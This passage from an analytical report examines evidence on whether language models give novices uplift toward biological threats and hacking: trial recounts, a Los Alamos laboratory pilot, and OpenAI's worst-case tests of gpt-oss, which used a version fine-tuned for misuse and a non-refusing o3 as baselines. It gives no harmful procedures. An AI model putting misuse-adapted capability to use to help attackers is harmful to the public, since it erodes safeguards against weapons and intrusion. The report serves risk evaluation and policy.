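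The original count still made a lack of laboratory skill look like the main problem. Of the 77 model users, 60 requested materials, and the trial's records listed 56 of those as having requested the right ones. Only 12 people finished. If 56 people had what they needed, 44 of them failed later, presumably during the laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND noticed that this count was too generous. Many people had requested several possible materials and had been counted as correct if their list included the right ones. The researchers instead checked each person's laboratory notebook for what they had used in their last attempt.

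| Model users | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| In the group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 (requested) | 33 (used) |
| Also used the right method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after the right choices | 21% (12 ÷ 56) | 41% (12 ÷ 29) |

The recount changes the explanation for most of the failures. Of the 65 model users who did not finish, 17 never requested materials. Another 31 ended up with the wrong materials or the wrong method, so they would have failed even with perfect manual skill. The remaining 17 made the right choices and still failed. In the original count, only four people had failed because of a wrong choice.

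A success rate of 41% is high for people with almost no laboratory experience and nobody to teach them. It fits Jia and colleagues' argument that beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills fairly quickly. Mak helped write both pieces, which SecureBio published nine days apart, so they are not independent opinions. But the notebook evidence is much stronger than the earlier essay's estimates from experience.

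The 41% is uncertain for two reasons. With a sample of 29, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable, in which case the other 31 would have succeeded less often even with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say nobody can know how those people would have done.

Counting only the last attempt can mislead in either direction. Someone might have started with the right materials, failed through clumsiness and then switched to the wrong ones. In the recount, that failure would count as a wrong choice of materials. Someone else might have identified the right materials in the final week and run out of time, which would make the practical work look harder than it was.

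If all 60 people in the model group who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The group's success rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% for the internet-only group. This rough estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the people who chose wrongly were as capable and had as much time as those who chose correctly. Still, better advice on this one step could have turned a null result for cloning into a sizeable gain.

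### Did the internet-only group make the same mistakes?

The recount describes the model users. It is unclear whether anyone has reviewed the internet-only group's notebooks in the same way. Without that information, the reanalysis can explain why model users failed but not why they did no better than the internet-only group.

Fourteen of the 76 internet-only participants finished the cloning task. If 29 of the 76 had also ended with the right materials and method, their success rate at the bench would be 48%, close to the model users' 41%, and the models would have given no advantage in choosing. If 40 had chosen correctly, the rate would be 35%, and the models would have made people worse at choosing and perhaps slightly better at the practical work. The final totals would be the same in both cases, even though the models' effect would differ.

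Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. That comparison used the same generous coding that proved misleading for the model users, so it cannot settle the question. Recounting the internet-only notebooks could probably settle it without a new experiment.

The chat logs also raise the question of whether the models or their users were at fault. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models did much worse when a prompt was badly written. A wrong choice might therefore have started with a model's mistake, a user leaving out necessary information, or both. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, much of the loss also came from what people failed to tell the model.

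For a novice relying on an old model, the outcome is the same either way, but the distinction matters more in estimating what the same model could do for a more skilled user. A person who knew which information to supply, or who thought to check the answer with another tool, might get past a step where these novices got stuck. Having several leading models to compare was evidently not enough for the 27 people who ended with the wrong materials, who did not find the mistake despite having up to eight weeks and unlimited attempts.

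Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they cope much better with poorly written prompts. They therefore suggest that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. This is sensible, particularly for cloning, where so many people failed before the practical work could succeed, but it predicts how people would perform from a test of models alone. Seventeen model users made the right choices and still failed, and a better answer to the first question would not have helped them.

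Because of this improvement, a mid-2025 model also adds little on this step for anyone who can use a 2026 model. Someone who uses the older model because newer ones refuse would still lose time to its errors.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study initially looked more favourable. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees with no wet-lab experience from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, including a mode that searches the web and writes a report. The other five had only the internet. Everyone attempted a common three-day procedure that makes harmless bacteria produce a protein.

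| Outcome | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Three finishers with o1 against one without it is weak evidence that the model helped. If o1 made no difference to who finished, random assignment would still put at least three of the four finishers in the o1 group about 26% of the time. With one finisher in the group without the model, all five o1 users would have had to finish for the one-sided p-value to fall below 0.05.

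Unlike Active Site's participants, these volunteers had help from experts, which makes even these numbers hard to interpret. When volunteers got stuck, an expert offered help, such as with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. Three of the six people who failed the first time then finished, two of them without o1. The help may have narrowed the gap between the groups, and because of it the second attempts cannot show whether o1 helps people recover from mistakes on their own.

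The pilot is more useful for its observations. In preliminary sessions, Romero-Severson and colleagues had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch through a camera, because they expected beginners to prefer spoken and visual instructions. Most volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

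The invented button is a small example of a model failing where it should have an advantage over a manual. A manual for the actual machine would at least have described the right controls. Video did not solve the problem in this early version, which is some reason to be cautious about expecting AI that can watch people work to replace a supervisor soon.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy, since most people could finish it without a model after two attempts and some help. They recommend tasks that few or no internet-only participants can complete, with added obstacles such as missing materials or mislabelled samples if necessary. Mislabelled samples would test error correction well, because participants would have to notice the problem before they could ask about it. But a task chosen so that the internet-only group fails can show only uplift or no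 effect, and it would exaggerate how often a model matters in ordinary laboratory work. Active Site's tasks, by contrast, were so hard that few people in either group finished them.

Laboratory trials are also slow. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people behind the Active Site trial argues that policy needs more studies of this depth, although they often do not fit into commercial release cycles. Participants got their last new model, Claude Opus 4.1, four days before the trial ended, and the results appeared six months later. That delay is a serious drawback for a company deciding whether to release its next model, but it matters less for judging a model people have already downloaded, because its trained parameters will be the same when the results come out.

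## Comparing a new open model with models already released

Once people can download a model, anyone can use it alongside the web and textbooks. A developer deciding whether to release another model can then ask what it would add to the models already available, as well as to web search, and the answers can be very different.

As an invented example, suppose novices average 20 points out of 100 on a planning task with web search alone, 45 with an old open-weight model and 50 with a new one. Users of the new model score 30 points more than those with web search alone, or 2.5 times as high, but only 5 points more than users of the old model, or about 1.1 times as high. The same score of 50 makes the new model look dangerous when compared with web search and nearly harmless when compared with the old model.

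How much a model adds also depends on the order of release. If the new model had come out first, it would have added the full 30 points, and the old model would then have added nothing.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

When OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it used both new and old models as baselines. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the larger model and a version they had adapted for misuse but did not release. In biology, they compared the adapted version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests as an upper limit on what an attacker might get from a closed model.

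OpenAI tested whether the adapted model reached what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. The tests involved no human users, so Wallace and colleagues compared the models' scores with one another and with experts' scores.

| Test | Expert baseline | Adapted gpt-oss against open models | Adapted gpt-oss against o3 |
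|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of making a weapon | About 20% | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 | 1 point higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Finding errors in procedures that are not online | 36.4% | Significantly above all three | Lower |
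| Four tests from SecureBio (average) | – | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | About level |

The adapted model beat the expert baseline on the long written answers but fell short of it on the other three tests for which the table gives a baseline. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

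The comparison probably overstates how far ahead gpt-oss was. Wallace and colleagues did not adapt the other open models for misuse or give them the same tools, so those models' worst-case abilities were higher than their scores. If an unadapted model matched the adapted gpt-oss, gpt-oss was unlikely to be a large advance.

The clearest exception is the test on procedures that are not online. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used, introduced a mistake into each and described what went wrong. Even the unadapted gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the other open models, though all the models scored below the expert baseline. Models should have the greatest advantage over web search on problems like these, so this one clear lead deserves more weight than an average across tests would give it.

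The SecureBio results are a real example of the pattern in the invented scores. Zhang's novices took versions of the same tests and were right about three and a half times as often with o3 and other models as with the internet alone. An open model about as good as o3 might therefore give considerable uplift over web search while scoring only a few points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. This is an inference, because those novices could switch between several models and gpt-oss cannot read images. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* also reports that, across a wider range of SecureBio's tasks, the adapted model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

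For hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. The adapted version scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, according to the model card. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Their paper reports some successes with hints, but the model card reports none. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones, which might deter an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed.

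These results suggest that gpt-oss had limited hacking ability by the standards of August 2025. They don't show how much it added beyond what other open models could already do, because OpenAI didn't test any of those models. OpenAI's reason was that even the strongest released models were well below its High threshold for hacking.

### A baseline that moved during the tests

At first, OpenAI mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its open-weight baseline, and SecureBio found that the adapted gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. The model card says these two were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Part of the reassurance therefore came from other companies' recent releases.

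METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR noted that o3 had exceeded the expert baselines on three of four earlier biology tests, falling short only on the one about errors in published procedures. That test therefore mattered a great deal to the judgement that o3, and models scoring below it, had not reached High capability.

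OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can check how the models ranked, but not how close gpt-oss came to the thresholds. This matters because a comparison with other models can show only that a release adds little to what they already provide, not that the total is acceptable.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal test scores may differ in how easily people can run them and how often they invent facts. The smaller gpt-oss runs on a system with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the largest open models need substantial computing power. A new model that scores no higher than models already released could still add risk if more people can run it.

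### The case for counting released models

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. If someone can already download a model that gives the same answers, withholding a new one prevents little harm, and people lose whatever good it would have done.

Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little after publishing a model's weights. When a closed model scores high, its developer can add safeguards and keep offering it. With an open model, the main decision is whether to release it, so it makes sense to ask what difference the release would make.

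The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

Because developers compete, a company that withholds a model may delay access to its abilities by only a few months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how OpenAI announced a closed model and DeepSeek a comparable open one in early 2025. New closed models pulled ahead a few months later, and then a DeepSeek update nearly caught up with them.

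A delay of a few months can still be useful if others spend it preparing defences. The argument also works only if the existing model is a substitute for the new one. A closed model that refuses a dangerous request is not a substitute for an open model that answers it, even if the closed one knows more. This is a weakness of using o3 without refusals as a baseline for gpt-oss. A lower score than o3's is evidence about how capable gpt-oss is, but most people could not use that version of o3.

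The same narrowing gap can support the opposite conclusion. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 points below OpenAI's leading closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other open models performed comparably. The paper gives this as a reason to take more care before each release, since nobody can take back a released model. Developers would have had more warning if open models had lagged far behind closed ones.

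### How small steps add up

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 warns that small marginal risks can add up to a much greater total risk. Developers might then release an unacceptably dangerous model without taking any step that looked large. With the invented scores, this could happen if four more models followed, each 5 points better than the last.

| Model | Average score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over web search |
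|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 45 | – | 25 |
| New model | 50 | 5 | 30 |
| Third model | 55 | 5 | 35 |
| Fourth model | 60 | 5 | 40 |
| Fifth model | 65 | 5 | 45 |
| Sixth model | 70 | 5 | 50 |

A rule that permits any model that adds no more than 5 points over the best one available would allow every release after the first. By the last release, the gain over web search would have doubled from 25 points to 50.

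Statistical tests make small steps even easier to overlook. If these scores were success rates, a trial would need nearly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change from 45% to 50%. A trial with 100 people in each group would miss it about nine times in ten. Researchers could honestly report no significant difference at every step, but they would easily detect the difference between web search and the sixth model.

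Wallace and colleagues accept the objection and recommend that developers of open models consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of risk without any clear jump. Their confidence intervals are several points wide on some tests, so a small real advance could easily go undetected.

A fixed limit would account for the accumulated increase. If developers agreed not to release any model that adds more than 40 points to web search, the fifth model would exceed the limit. But its developer could reply that people already have the fourth model, so withholding the fifth would prevent only a 5-point rise. Each developer may be right that withholding its own model changes little, even though withholding all of the models could prevent a large increase. A limit therefore works best if most developers keep to it.

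The accumulation is not inevitable, because defences can improve too. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models give more uplift. For example, better screening of orders for dangerous materials could reduce the harm someone with a good plan can do.

### What the November 2026 framework proposes

Concordia AI and Z.AI try to accommodate both views in their framework, published in November 2026. They recommend comparing a new open model with existing tools and closed models, then setting the level of scrutiny by how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level would get standardised tests, and one well below that level would get lighter checks.

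The framework also sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards. Developers can fully release a model in the green zone. They should restrict access to a model in the yellow zone or release it in stages, and they should suspend the release of a model in the red zone. The assessment has to cover versions that others might modify for misuse. Concordia AI and Z.AI would set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw an open model.

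They recognise that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable by itself, so they want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. This is sensible, but they do not say how often to do the review or how large a total increase should stop a release.

Giving open models less scrutiny the further they trail the best closed models could bring the problem back. Suppose an open model scores 60 when the best closed model also scores 60. A year later, the best closed model scores 85, so another open model scoring 60 looks well behind and gets lighter checks, although it can help an attacker just as much as the first. The red zone offers some protection because it depends on specified unacceptable outcomes rather than on what competitors have released.

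Z.AI has a commercial interest in rules that allow open releases, but its GLM-5.3 release is also an example of how a company can slow the process down. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### When web search contains AI

Web search has become a less stable baseline, both because of released models and because search engines now show AI-written answers alongside ordinary links. Researchers must remove these answers to keep an internet-only group free of AI. OpenAI barred them in its GPT-4 study, and Zhang and colleagues and Active Site kept them out of their trials. Excluding them made the comparisons cleaner but less representative of how people now search.

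Search tools are also becoming harder to distinguish from language models. One baseline that Wallace and colleagues used, Perplexity Deep Research, searches the web and appears to use DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model.

Suppose ordinary search with AI-written answers would raise the novices' average from 20 to 30. Their average of 50 with the new model would then be 30 points higher than with AI-free search, 20 higher than with ordinary search and 5 higher than with the old open model. All three figures could be correct. Anyone who reports uplift over web search now has to say whether the search included AI and whether people could also use models already released.

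If AI-written answers in search results help people, trials that block them overstate what a chatbot adds for someone searching today. If such a trial found no difference, that would still suggest a chatbot adds little to ordinary search, subject to the trial's uncertainty, because the AI-written answers would only have made the comparison group stronger. But the answers could also mislead people or fail to appear for dangerous questions, so trials need a third group that can search as it normally would to measure how much difference they make. Bean and colleagues did something similar in their medical trial by letting the comparison group use whatever it would normally use at home.

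A comparison group without AI is still useful, even though fewer people now search without it. It gives researchers a steadier baseline for measuring how much language models have added in total, which comparisons between successive models can miss.
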